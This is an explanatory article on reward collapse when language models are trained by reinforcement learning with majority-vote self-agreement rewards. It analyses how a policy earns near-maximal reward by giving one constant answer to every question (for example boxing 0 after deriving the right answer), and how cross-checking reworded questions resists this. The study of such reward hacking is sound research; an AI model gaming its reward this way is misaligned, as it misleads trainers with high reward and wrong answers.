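# How separating answers from the agreement check resists reward collapse in label-free training

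## What is reward collapse in training without answer keys?

Reward collapse is a failure in reinforcement learning of language models in which the measured reward climbs close to its maximum while the model's answers get sharply worse. Researchers have seen it mostly in mathematics, when they train a model on questions without correct answers and reward it for agreeing with itself. One proposed protection is to compare the model's answers with answers to a reworded question, or with answers from an older copy of the model or a separate model.

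### Training with an answer key

In reinforcement learning, the model produces responses, a rule assigns each one a number called the reward, and training adjusts the model's weights to make highly rewarded responses more probable. The model being trained is called the *policy* because it maps each question to a probability distribution over answers. A single sampled response is called a *rollout*. In mathematics, a rollout usually contains some working and ends in a final answer that a program can extract.

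If the correct answers are known, the reward can be 1 when the final answer matches the key and 0 otherwise. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero on this principle and put no constraints on the reasoning that led to the answer. Its single-try accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Training cannot alter the key, which is outside the model, so only correct answers earn full reward unless the key contains errors.

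However, the supply of answer keys is limited. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out that human evaluation gets more expensive as chains of reasoning grow longer, and that evaluators may need a model's help to find mistakes in problems near or beyond expert difficulty. They also warn that doing without people carries a risk, because the less a reward depends on independent evidence, the more exposed it is to correlated errors and to exploitation by the policy.

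### Agreement in place of the key

In 2025 two groups replaced the key with a vote. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, called their method test-time reinforcement learning. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, called theirs self-rewarded training, or SRT. The reward is the same in both. The trainer samples several rollouts on one question, extracts their final answers, and takes the most common one as the *pseudo-label*, an answer that training treats as correct although nobody has verified it. Each rollout y then earns

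r(y) = 1 if answer(y) = majority answer, and 0 otherwise.

This is the *self-agreement reward*. Zuo and colleagues drew 64 rollouts for the vote and trained on 32 of them, using the unlabelled test questions as training data. Shafayat and colleagues used the same 32 rollouts for both the vote and training, mostly on larger collections of competition problems.

Voting helps because a majority answer tends to be right more often than a single rollout. In an early result, Zuo and colleagues used no labels and raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024. In another run, a smaller model's average accuracy ended more than 20 points above that of its own initial majority vote, so the model had done more than memorise its first round of votes.

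Those gains came despite poor labels. On AIME 2024 the majority answer was correct only 37% of the time at the start of training, yet 92% of the individual rewards matched those a true answer key would have given. Suppose the question is how many primes lie below 40 (there are 12) and the policy produces eight rollouts. Two count 1 as a prime and answer 13, one answers 12, and the other five each give a different wrong number. The pseudo-label is 13, which is wrong, but the other five wrong answers still correctly get 0, so only three of the eight rewards are mistaken. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". It can happen when the wrong answers are scattered, as they were in their case, where the most frequent answer made up only 16.6% of the untrained model's predictions.

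If five rollouts instead end in 13, two in 12 and one in 11, the label is the same wrong number, but seven of the eight rewards are mistaken, and both correct rollouts go unrewarded. The next round of votes will probably lean further towards 13. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this loop, in which a popular wrong answer earns reward and its share of the vote grows each round. A more recent paper, *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), identifies the reliability of the pseudo-labels as the critical condition for methods of this kind.

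### From rewards to updates

A reward does not change the policy directly. Most of the work discussed here uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores each rollout against the other rollouts on the same question. The score is the *advantage*:

A_i = (r_i − mean) / std

Here r_i is the reward of rollout i, and the mean and standard deviation are computed over the group. Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

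If five of eight rollouts match the label, the mean reward is 5/8 = 0.625 and the standard deviation is √(0.625 × 0.375) ≈ 0.484. Each match gets (1 − 0.625)/0.484 ≈ +0.77, and each miss gets (0 − 0.625)/0.484 ≈ −1.29, so the eight scores sum to zero. (Software that divides by 7 instead of 8 when it computes the standard deviation gives scores slightly closer to zero.) The calculation doesn't depend on whether the label is correct, so five rollouts that match a wrong label still get +0.77 each.

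*Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) gives the advantage of a match as the square root of misses over matches, which is √(3/5) here. A lone match among eight rollouts would get √7, or about +2.65, so GRPO pushes hardest towards matching answers when matches are rare. If the label comes from outside the group, a single accidental match can produce a strong push.

If all eight rewards are equal, every r_i equals the mean, so every numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, and trainers set the advantages to zero, so the question contributes no update. *DAPO* (2025) describes a large open-source training system that discards such groups and samples more questions until the batch is full.

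The update also shrinks before the group becomes unanimous. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that for rewards of 0 and 1 the size of a question's update scales with the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group of eight rollouts, the standard deviation is 0.5 when four earn the reward, about 0.48 when five do, 0.33 when seven do and 0 when all eight do. A group produces no update when all its rollouts get the same reward. If each rollout earns the reward with probability p, the chance of this in a group of G rollouts is p^G + (1−p)^G, a formula that *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) also uses. For eight rollouts, the chance is about 2% at p = 0.625 and about 66% at p = 0.95.

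SRT used a different algorithm, which subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts and skips the division. Equal rewards give zero there too.

With an answer key, a group of rollouts gives no learning signal when the policy has solved the question every time or failed it every time. If self-agreement uses the same rollouts to vote and train, the rewards cannot all be zero, because at least one rollout gave the winning answer. They are all one whenever the rollouts agree, even on a wrong answer. A policy that answers 13 in every rollout gets full reward, so the reward no longer changes its weights, though the penalty many trainers add for drifting from the starting model still can.

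GRPO also never compares answers to different questions, which matters just as much for collapse. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the advantage measures only how a response compares with others to the same prompt. A policy that always answers "0", both to the primes question and to a question about triangles, produces a perfect consensus in each group. This is a *constant answer*, one fixed final answer to every question. It is the extreme case of an *input-invariant answer*, which is any answer that does not depend on the question's content.

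### The signature of collapse

Reward collapse has occurred only when both the measured reward nears its maximum and true accuracy falls sharply. Shafayat and colleagues saw both in a model that ended up answering 1 to every prompt. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the majority-vote reward kept rising as accuracy on test problems fell.

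A rising reward is not enough to show collapse, because reward also rises when training succeeds. Falling or stagnant accuracy alone can have other causes. Some of Zuo and colleagues' runs failed because of an unsuitable sampling temperature or batch size. In those runs the model's output stayed highly random throughout, whereas a collapsed policy gives highly consistent final answers. A trainer with no labels sees only the reward, and measuring accuracy requires at least a few questions with known answers. Shafayat and colleagues found that 1% of their training set, held out with its labels, was enough to locate the point where performance peaked.

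On a plot of test accuracy, collapse resembles ordinary overfitting, in which a model improves on its training questions but gets worse on new ones. But an overfitted policy trained with an answer key still gets its training questions right, though it has learned them too narrowly. In a collapse, the policy gets its training questions wrong and still receives full reward, because the pseudo-labels have become wrong too. He and colleagues tracked this by comparing each training reward with the one a true answer key would have given. Agreement between the two declined while the training reward kept rising.

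Collapse also differs from the strange text that some other label-free rewards produce. One family of methods rewards the policy's confidence, measured by the probabilities it assigns to each token (a word or piece of a word), rather than agreement between rollouts. In He and colleagues' comparison, rewarding the product of those probabilities led to very short responses, since every extra token lowers the product. Rewarding low average uncertainty led to repetition, since repeating a predictable phrase brings the average down. Both problems arise because the reward depends on the wording of the response, whereas the self-agreement reward depends only on the final answer. The collapsed model that Shafayat and colleagues examined did write gibberish around its answer, but only the constant final answer earned the reward.

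### Who produces each side of the comparison?

Every reward described so far compares the policy's answer with a reference, and the part that supplies the reference is the *agreement check*. People produce the reference when there is an answer key, but in self-agreement it comes from the policy's current rollouts on the question, the same ones being scored. *Decoupling* means taking the pseudo-label from another input or another model, so that the rollouts being scored do not produce it. The label may come from the policy's answers to a reworded version of the question, from an older copy of the policy, or from a model with its own weights.

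He et al. divide rewards into intrinsic ones, which come from models' own outputs, and external ones, which come from sources such as running a program or checking a formal proof. They class votes over reworded questions and votes across several models as intrinsic, together with plain majority voting, and argue that intrinsic rewards in general amplify preferences the model already has. On that view, decoupling adds no outside evidence about the truth. That seems right, since no decoupled check can certify that an answer is correct. But collapse is a narrower problem than error, and a check with no access to the truth may still make it harder for a policy to earn full reward by ignoring the question.

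Two tests help determine whether a check is vulnerable to reward collapse. The solo test is whether the policy can maximize its reward by changing only itself. The joint test is whether the policy and the check can settle together in a degenerate state.

Suppose a student, Ana, has a worksheet of 50 questions and no answer key. If she fills it in twice and marks one copy against the other, she can write 0 in every space on both and score 50 out of 50, without reading the questions or needing anyone's help. A model rewarded for agreeing with itself can likewise earn full reward on its own by giving the same answer to every question.

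Now suppose Ana and Ben work separately and mark each other's sheets. If only Ana switches to writing 0 everywhere, she scores only where Ben also wrote 0, perhaps on two questions out of 50. She now earns 4% of the maximum reward instead of 100%, and this arrangement passes the solo test. In general, a constant answer earns a share of the maximum reward equal to the share of questions on which the check gives that answer.

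The solo test is meant to detect when a policy can earn full reward with answers that ignore the question, because the label changes to match them. A policy trained against a fixed key can also reach full reward by changing only itself, but it does so by learning the keyed answer to each question, which is harder and is the purpose of training.

Swapping sheets does not determine the result of the joint test. If Ana and Ben both write 0 everywhere, each gives the other full marks, and whichever of them changes an answer first loses a mark. They can reach this state without conspiring if each adjusts, over many worksheets, to what the other tends to write. The corresponding state in training is a *joint fixed point*, where training changes neither the policy nor the check. In GRPO, all rewards in every group are then 1, so all advantages are 0 for both Ana's and Ben's updates, and neither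 changes.

If Ben has handed in his sheet and cannot revise it, he and Ana can no longer drift into all zeros together. Ana's best strategy is then to copy Ben's sheet, mistakes included. When both sheets can change, a degenerate equilibrium exists, but whether training reaches it depends on where the two start and how each responds to the other.

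## Why can a policy satisfy an agreement check that it supplies itself?

The self-agreement reward measures only how concentrated a policy's answers are on each question. In the primes example, five of eight rollouts answered 13, two answered 12 and one answered 11, so the average reward was 5/8. If the 13s and 12s were swapped, most rollouts would be correct, but the average reward would still be 5/8. Any other relabelling of the answers gives the same result, so the reward cannot depend on whether the answers are correct.

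### Every unanimous policy earns full reward

With many rollouts per question, the average reward on a question x approaches the probability of the policy's most likely answer:

R(x) = max over a of π(a | x)

Here π(a | x) is the probability that a rollout on x ends in the answer a. R(x) equals 1 exactly when the policy gives the same answer every time. A policy that gives one fixed answer to each question therefore earns the maximum reward, whether or not those answers are correct. For 50 questions whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, as on AIME, there are 1000^50, or 10^150, ways to assign the answers. One of these matches the answer key, and 1,000 give the same answer to every question.

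Shafayat and colleagues conclude that giving the same response to every input is an optimal policy for this reward, and that continued training can be expected to lead to it. The first claim is correct, but the second doesn't follow from it, because only a tiny minority of optimal policies respond this way. A policy could also earn full reward by solving every question, or by always giving the answer it already preferred for each one. Shafayat and colleagues partly recognise this, adding that the degenerate solution is most likely when it is easier to learn than the real task.

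Among the optima, the penalty for drifting from the starting model slightly disfavours constant answers. Trainers usually subtract a coefficient β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. The smallest divergence for a policy that always ends in the answer a is ln(1/q), where q is the starting model's probability of answering a. The policy reaches this minimum by keeping the starting model's rollouts that end in a, in their original proportions, and dropping the rest. Suppose the starting model answers 13 to the primes question 30% of the time and 0 only once in 10,000. The divergence is then 1.2 for always answering 13 and 9.2 for always answering 0. SRT used a β of 0.001, so the penalties would be 0.0012 and 0.0092, and against a reward of 1 that difference is far too small to rule out a constant answer.

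### What training does to one question

Two papers prove that majority-vote training makes a policy more certain of what it already prefers. In *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) prove that, under plain majority voting, the probability of the policy's most likely answer to a question converges to 1 as training proceeds. If that answer is wrong, the policy still becomes certain of it. This result motivates their own method, CoVo, which rewards features of the reasoning as well as the answer.

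He and colleagues give more detail in what they call the sharpening mechanism. Let p be the probability of the current majority answer. If training held the pseudo-label fixed and ran until the reward minus the drift penalty was as high as possible, the new probability would be

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). If that answer starts with probability p = 5/8, and β = 1 for simplicity, the first round raises its odds from 1.67 to 4.53 and p from 0.63 to 0.82. A second round raises p to 0.92. Real training takes one gradient step per round and covers only part of that distance.

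Their theorem assumes that the majority answer never changes and that its probability p grows at every step. Under those assumptions, p converges to 1, and the policy ends up producing only the starting model's rollouts that reach the initial majority answer.

This result explains less about collapse than it seems to. A policy that answers each question with the starting model's majority answer is as accurate as that model's majority vote, which is usually more accurate than a single rollout. If the assumptions always held, accuracy would normally rise and then level off. Accuracy can fall close to zero only if many initially correct majority answers become wrong, which the theorem assumes never happens. The proposition by Zhang and colleagues has the same gap. Their introduction mentions a policy that outputs "0" for all mathematics problems, but under the proposition the policy settles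 on a separate answer for each question.

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, show one way in which a majority can change. They study questions whose answers are single tokens, such as multiple-choice letters, and say that a question has locked in once one answer reaches a probability of 95%. The leading answer gains on the others on average, but each vote uses only a few rollouts, so chance can put the runner-up ahead. When two answers start close together and each answer has its own adjustable score, the runner-up wins with probability

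P(runner-up wins) = P(Y > g/s)

where Y is a standard normal variable, g is the initial gap between the two scores and s is the noise that the votes add over the course of the race. The chance is 50% when the answers start level and about 16% when the gap equals one unit of noise. In one simulated example the runner-up won 30% of the time. The lead usually changed hands for the last time long before the question locked in. In the sets of questions that they kept training for 300 steps, no other answer later overtook the winner on any of the 1,792 questions that had locked in.

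In a real network, the scores of different answers depend on the same weights, so an update that lowers the score of an unpopular third answer also shifts the gap between the top two. Hwang and colleagues measured these side effects before training and used them to simulate which answer would win. They then fine-tuned three models on multiple-choice questions, with up to 64 questions sharing the trained weights. The simulations predicted the winning answers better than a statistical model fitted to the actual outcomes. A formula that ignored the side effects did so badly that they had to increase its step size 12- to 40-fold. Even without the influence of other questions, then, the final answer to a question depends on more than the votes on that question.

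### What the experiments found

The SRT run by Shafayat and colleagues shows a fall that the one-question results do not explain. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the DAPO collection of 17,398 mathematics problems, using 16 questions per step, and tested it on three other sets of competition problems. At first it improved about as quickly as a model trained with the answer key. Accuracy peaked at around 400–600 steps, at roughly twice the starting model's level, and then fell. The reward and the KL divergence from the starting model both jumped as it did so. After 1,200 steps, the policy answered 1 to every prompt. Its whole response to a question about perfect squares was the word "espionage", a dash and a boxed 1. (The box is a formatting command that marks the final answer so that a program can extract it.)

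At 16 questions per step, the policy had trained on between 6,400 and 9,600 questions when its accuracy peaked, or at most 55% of the collection. If the trainer went through the collection without repeats, as is standard, no question had come up twice by then. The decline therefore cannot have come from repeated votes on the same question, the process that the two proofs describe. The policy must have learned something that carried over to new questions.

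He and colleagues found the same rise and fall with a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, also on DAPO problems. Early on, majority voting matched or beat training with the answer key. They then varied the sampling temperature, the batch size for each update, the drift penalty and the number of rollouts, but nearly every setting eventually led to a decline. When they combined the most stable choices, training still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, after about four passes through the data.

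They conclude that collapse is inevitable and that its timing depends mainly on what the model knew at the start. Their comparison of models supports the claim about timing better than the claim that collapse is inevitable. They tracked how often the rewards matched those an answer key would have given. For Llama-3.1-8B this measure failed by step 40, and for Qwen2.5-1.5B it was near zero by step 200. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a relative of Qwen2.5-1.5B with further fine-tuning, stayed above 80% for the whole run. It might have collapsed later, but the experiment doesn't show that.

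Training can also change a policy's final answer while leaving the reasoning before it largely intact, as happened in two responses reported by Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*. They trained several models with majority voting, and only the mathematics-specialised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B sustained its performance. Qwen2.5-3B, trained on 1,024 science questions, improved for a while and collapsed after 500 steps. At step 846 it correctly calculated that a sugar solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then boxed 0 as its answer. On a question about the maximum speed of a wheel, it derived the correct formula and again boxed 0. Both responses earned full reward because all the other rollouts had boxed 0 too.

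A policy can raise its self-agreement reward by replacing answers it derived correctly with a constant one, even on questions it can usually solve, as long as it sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose it reaches the correct answer in 90% of its rollouts on a question. Its average self-agreement reward is then 0.9, and boxing 0 every time would raise that to 1. With an answer key, the same switch would cut the average from 0.9 to 0.

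### How one answer spreads to every question

A policy uses the same weights for all questions, so training on one question changes its answers to others. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) measured this effect in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. Each question has a gradient, the direction in which its rewards push the weights. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small step along a question's own gradient changed the output on that question only 1.7 to 1.9 times as much as a step along another question's gradient did. In a batch of 64 to 128 questions, most of the change in a question's output therefore comes from the other questions. On the Qwen3 models, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 0.4% of the change in its output.

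This gives an advantage to any answer that is moderately popular on many questions. Imagine 100 hard questions with eight rollouts each. On each question, two rollouts answer 0 and the other six each give a different number. The answer 0 wins all 100 votes, although it makes up only a quarter of the answers. Each of the 100 updates makes 0 more likely on its own question, and probably also on the other 99 and on questions the policy has not seen yet. A wrong answer that wins on only one question gets no such help. This account of how collapse begins is a conjecture, because the published examples show the collapsed policy but not the votes that led to it. Hwang and colleagues do cite a result by Ding (2026) that questions sharing weights can collapse together.

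A constant answer is also easy to learn. A policy that always answers 0 gets full reward on any question, including those it cannot solve. If a policy has only memorised one answer to each training question, its repeated answers to a new question will still differ. The only other way to earn full reward on new questions is to answer each one consistently, which is much harder when the problems are difficult.

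If ease of learning matters, collapse should come sooner on hard questions, and Shafayat and colleagues found that it did. Their model collapsed earlier on DAPO than on an easier collection of 12,000 problems, where collapse took more than two passes through the data. They also trained on only the easiest third of DAPO, selected either with the answer key or by the size of the starting model's majority, which needs no labels. Neither version collapsed in three passes. The reward quickly settled at around 0.9, so switching to a constant answer could have raised it by only about 0.1. They caution that longer training might still have caused collapse.

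Once a constant answer is common, the reward also makes it hard for the policy to abandon. If seven of eight rollouts answer 0 and one correctly answers 12, GRPO gives each 0 an advantage of about +0.38 and the 12 an advantage of about −2.65. The strongest push in the group therefore makes the correct rollout less likely. When all eight answer 0, only the drift penalty can still pull the policy back, and in the SRT run it was too weak to do so.

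### Why small training sets can be safe

The lack of updates after unanimity can also protect a policy from collapse, if the policy becomes unanimous on each question before one answer spreads to all the questions. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 600 steps on each of several random subsets of DAPO, which ranged from 32 to 16,384 questions. The runs with 32 and 128 questions stayed stable, and those with 512 or more collapsed. When they repeated the three smallest sizes with three random seeds, the runs on 32 questions never collapsed and the runs on 512 always did.

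Shafayat and colleagues saw the same stability when they trained on the 30 questions of AIME 2024. On nearly every question, the policy ended up repeating a single response, yet its accuracy stayed high. It had reached an optimum other than giving the same answer to every question. Their explanation is that the policy quickly settles on its answers to a small set of questions, after which the updates fade. A large collection keeps supplying new questions on which the policy still disagrees with itself, so training keeps pushing it towards one simple answer for all of them.

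He and colleagues offer a related explanation, that a policy can fit a few questions through small, local changes. After 600 steps on 32 questions, the policy's KL divergence from the starting model was only 0.057, about half its value on 512 questions. This difference is consistent with their explanation but doesn't show which changes caused the collapse.

Small training sets can be safe even when the pseudo-labels are wrong, so wrong labels alone do not cause reward collapse. He and colleagues chose 32 questions on which the starting model's majority answer was almost always incorrect. After 100 training steps, the policy had become certain of wrong answers to these questions, and none of the pseudo-labels matched the answer key. Yet its accuracy improved on AIME 2024 and on another competition set.

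### When wrong votes cancel out

Wilson and colleagues explain why training can work despite so many wrong labels. They compared two updates computed from the same rollouts, one using majority votes and the other using the answer key. The two can differ only on questions where the majority is wrong. If those errors push the weights in unrelated directions, their effects largely cancel across a batch, while the useful parts of the updates add up.

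They split the difference into a part that only makes the step shorter and a part that turns it in another direction. Let D be the size of the turning part relative to the answer-key update. It depends on the batch size B, the fraction w of questions with a wrong majority, and how well the individual pushes line up:

D² = w · (s_e² / s_g²) · [1 + (wB − 1)ρ_e] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_g]

Here s_e and s_g are the typical sizes of the error and answer-key pushes for one question. The alignments ρ_e and ρ_g measure how much these pushes share a direction across questions, with 0 meaning no shared direction.

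A larger batch averages out unrelated errors, but not errors that many questions share. Suppose 30% of the majorities are wrong, the two kinds of push are equally large and ρ_g is 0.02. If the errors share no direction, D is about 0.22 in a batch of 256 questions and 0.08 in a batch of 2,560. If the errors are as well aligned as the correct pushes, D is 0.35 in the smaller batch and 0.31 in the larger one.

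At the start of training on Qwen3-4B-Base, the errors were close to the unrelated case. The average alignment between answer-key pushes was 0.022 on questions with a correct majority and 0.0066 on those with a wrong one. For the errors, it was 0.0004 and 0.0002, about the same as for random rewards. After Wilson and colleagues corrected for the limited number of questions, the majority-vote and answer-key updates pointed in the same direction across five models, within measurement error. In one batch, the combined update made correct answers more likely on 82% of the 76 questions with a wrong majority.

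They also reversed some of the rewards on purpose. Reversing up to 30% of them at random left the direction of the update intact, but reversing the same fraction by a rule that targeted the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones destroyed it. Both tests had the same number of errors, so the damage came from the pattern the errors shared.

Giving the same answer to every question is a shared error of this kind. If 13 wrongly wins the vote on one question and 7 on another, the two mistakes push the policy towards different outputs, whereas if 0 wrongly wins both, they push it towards the same output. A policy could therefore learn well early in training even when many votes are wrong, then collapse once the wrong votes start to favour the same answer.

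The measurements leave out some of the questions where this is most likely to begin. An answer key produces no update on questions that the policy always gets right or always gets wrong, so Wilson and colleagues excluded both kinds from the comparison, leaving 164 of 256 questions for Qwen3-4B-Base. But when all the rollouts are wrong and disagree with each other, the majority vote can still produce an update, which can only favour a wrong answer. The close match between the two updates is therefore weak evidence about the hardest questions. It also does not make the two kinds of training equivalent over a whole run, since the policy trained with the answer key ended with more accurate majority votes on new problems.

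In self-agreement training, a shared error also changes the labels used to check for it. If an update makes the answer 0 slightly more common on 1,000 questions, 0 wins more of the next votes on them, and each new win pushes the policy further towards 0. If the pseudo-labels came from a source the update had not affected, most of the extra zeros would not match them and would receive no reward.

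## What changes when the check reads a reworded question?

If a policy makes a mistake because of how a question is phrased, it may avoid that mistake when the question is reworded. *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) bases a training method on this idea. In Co-rewarding-I, the policy's answers to one wording of a question supply the pseudo-labels for another.

### Crossing the labels

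Before training, a separate model, Qwen3-32B, rewrites every question. It is instructed to change the wording and the real-world setting but keep the mathematics and the answer. In one original question, Sam earns $60 for each day he works in a 20-day period, loses $30 for each day he misses and ends up with $660. In the rewrite, a contractor pays a fine for each day of delay. Both questions ask for the number of days missed or delayed, which is 6.

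The policy then answers both versions, with eight rollouts on each. The trainer finds the majority answer on each version and uses it to score the rollouts on the other:

A_i = (r(v′, y_i) − mean) / std

A′_i = (r(v, y′_i) − mean) / std

Here y_i is a rollout on the original question, y′_i is a rollout on the rewrite, and v and v′ are the respective majority answers. The reward r is again 1 for a match and 0 for a miss. The mean and standard deviation cover the eight rollouts on one version of the question. Both sets of advantages update the same weights.

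In the earlier question about primes below 40, the correct answer, 12, lost to 13 by two rollouts to five. The reworded question might be how many lockers in a row numbered 1 to 39 have a number with exactly two divisors. This wording makes it harder to count 1 by mistake, so six rollouts might answer 12 and two might answer 13.

| Version | Rollouts | Label under self-agreement | Label when crossed | Average reward when crossed |
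|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primes below 40 | 13 ×5, 12 ×2, 11 ×1 | 13 | 12 | 2/8 |
| Lockers | 12 ×6, 13 ×2 | 12 | 13 | 2/8 |

Crossing moves the wrong label from the original question to the lockers question. On the original question, the two correct rollouts now get an advantage of +1.73 each and the other six get −0.58 each. On the lockers question, the two wrong rollouts get +1.73 each and the six correct ones get −0.58 each.

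The outcome depends on which majority is larger. If 12 and 13 were the only possible answers, the groups were large and the policy could adjust its answers to each version separately, each version would move towards the other's majority until the smaller majority disappeared. Both would then settle on the same answer. Here the wrong majority is smaller, so both versions would end at 12, but they would have ended at 13 if it had been larger.

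### What the policy no longer controls

With many rollouts, the average reward on a pair of questions approaches

R(x, x′) = ½ [π(a′ | x) + π(a | x′)]

where a is the policy's most likely answer to the original question x, and a′ its most likely answer to the rewrite x′. R equals 1 only if the policy always gives the same answer to both versions. A policy that always answers 13 to the primes question and 12 to the lockers question would get full reward under self-agreement, but gets nothing here.

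Checking agreement across two wordings of a question rules out most of the policies that majority voting would reward fully. For 50 pairs of questions with answers from 0 to 999, there are 1000^100 ways to give one fixed answer to each of the 100 texts. Only 1000^50 of them give matching answers within every pair. These include policies that make the same mistake in both wordings and policies that give the same answer to every question.

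A rollout also no longer votes on its own label, so all eight rollouts in a group can fail to match the label, and the group then produces no update. If a policy becomes certain of different answers to the two versions of a question, it gets zero reward on both, at least until training on other questions shifts its answers.

The policy still produces both labels, because Qwen3-32B writes the reworded question but doesn't answer it. Like Ana marking her own second copy, the policy can earn full reward by answering 0 to every question, so Co-rewarding-I fails the solo test. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that its supervision is "partially entangled with the policy", and claim only that rewording makes trivial solutions harder to reach.

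### Stable on MATH, unstable on DAPO-14k

Zhang and colleagues trained six models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Five were from the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families, and the sixth was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The main training sets were MATH, with 7,500 competition problems, and DAPO-14k, the 14,109 English questions in the DAPO collection. They used GRPO with batches of 128 questions, for 170–220 steps on MATH and 300–330 on DAPO-14k. To track accuracy during training, they tested the models on 5,000 separate MATH problems.

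On MATH, plain majority voting collapsed in several runs, while Co-rewarding-I stayed stable. In three Qwen models, the share of correct pseudo-labels under majority voting peaked early and then fell sharply, especially on harder questions. With crossed labels, it held steady on both the original and reworded questions.

The difference in final scores is smaller. On MATH500, a set of 500 test problems, Co-rewarding-I beat majority voting on all six models, by 0.2 to 3.4 percentage points. On 83 problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), it did better on four models and worse on two.

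Such scores can hide a collapse, because a table may list a model's score from before its accuracy fell. In the main results, Qwen3-4B-Base trained on DAPO-14k by majority voting scores 73.4% on MATH500. A separate comparison lists 73.4% as its score before collapse and 2.8% as its score after. The accuracy curves are therefore better evidence about stability than the scores in the main results.

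On DAPO-14k, those curves show that Co-rewarding-I collapsed too. Its reported MATH500 scores were close to those of majority voting on Qwen3-8B-Base (78.4% against 78.6%) and Qwen3-4B-Base (73.8% against 73.4%), though it still led by 3.2 points on the Llama model. With Qwen3-4B-Base trained on a third set, Open-RS (7,000 questions), Co-rewarding-I scored almost 20 points higher than majority voting on grade-school word problems, but 3 points lower on MATH500 and 5 points lower on AMC.

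Even when training is stable, crossing the labels doesn't stop a policy from narrowing its range of answers. In one test, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B directly on the AMC problems without their answers. Co-rewarding-I gave slightly higher average accuracy than majority voting (45.8% against 44.4%). But with 64 attempts per problem, the Co-rewarding-I model solved only 73% of the problems at least once, compared with 86% for the majority-voting model and 76% for the untrained model.

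### Does crossing the labels help, or do the extra questions?

Co-rewarding-I trains on twice as many question texts as ordinary majority voting, so its gains might come from the extra text. To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained two models on both the original questions and the rewrites but let each version's majority label its own rollouts. They ran this comparison only on MATH. Crossing the labels between versions did better in 11 of the 16 model-benchmark pairs.

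The margins were mostly small. For Qwen3-8B-Base, crossing raised the MATH500 score from 80.2% to 81.2%. That is a difference of five problems, and it is smaller than the sampling error, which is about 1.8 points for a score near 80% on 500 problems. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, majority voting on the original questions alone reached 89.8%. Adding the rewrites raised this to 93.5% and crossing the labels raised it to 93.7%, so almost all of the gain came from the extra text.

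Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Harmony*, ran a similar comparison and got the opposite result. In their method, the policy learns to rewrite the questions itself during training. When they replaced their rule for choosing labels, crossed labels scored slightly below labels from each version's own majority.

| MATH500 accuracy | Each version labels itself | Labels crossed |
|---|---|---|
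| Qwen3-8B-Base, Zhang and colleagues | 80.2% | 81.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Zhang and colleagues | 48.0% | 50.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, Wang and colleagues | 77.3% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, Wang and colleagues | 79.0% | 78.4% |

The two experiments used different training data as well as different rewriters. Wang and colleagues trained on the test questions, without labels, whereas Zhang and colleagues used a separate training set. But if crossing had a large effect on accuracy, it would probably have appeared in both experiments.

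Wang and colleagues also reran Co-Reward, an earlier version of Co-rewarding-I, as a baseline for their own method. They replaced Qwen3-32B with rewriters about the same size as the policy and gave plain majority voting an equal number of rollouts. Across five models and six benchmarks, Co-Reward scored higher than majority voting in 13 cases, lower in 16 and the same in one. It scored higher on GSM8K with all five models. On AIME 2024 and a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored lower in nine of the ten comparisons and tied in the other.

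In the rerun, accuracy fell significantly after its peak in five of the 30 Co-Reward runs and three of the 30 majority-voting runs. A fall in accuracy alone doesn't prove reward collapse. The rerun gives no sign that rewording made training more stable, though the difference between five and three runs is too small to show that it made training less stable.

Their own method had no such declines. It chooses one label for both versions, the answer a with the highest harmonic mean

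2·p₀(a)·p₁(a) / (p₀(a) + p₁(a))

where p₀ and p₁ are the shares of rollouts that give the answer on the original question and on the rewrite. In the primes example, 12 scores 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 / 1 = 0.375 and 13 scores about 0.357, so 12 becomes the label for both versions. Crossing would have trained the lockers question towards 13.

This rule favours answers with support in both wordings, but the policy still supplies all the votes. The theorem behind it assumes that p₀(a) + p₁(a) is below 1 for every answer, so it does not cover a policy that is already certain of one answer. The label can also depend on which responses happen to be sampled. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Marginalized Self-Rewarding RL Drives Zero-Label Self-Evolving*, took one correct and one incorrect response to a DAPO question and placed each in 100 freshly sampled groups. The reward for the same response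 varied from group to group under both the harmonic-mean rule and plain majority voting.

### How good must the rewrites be?

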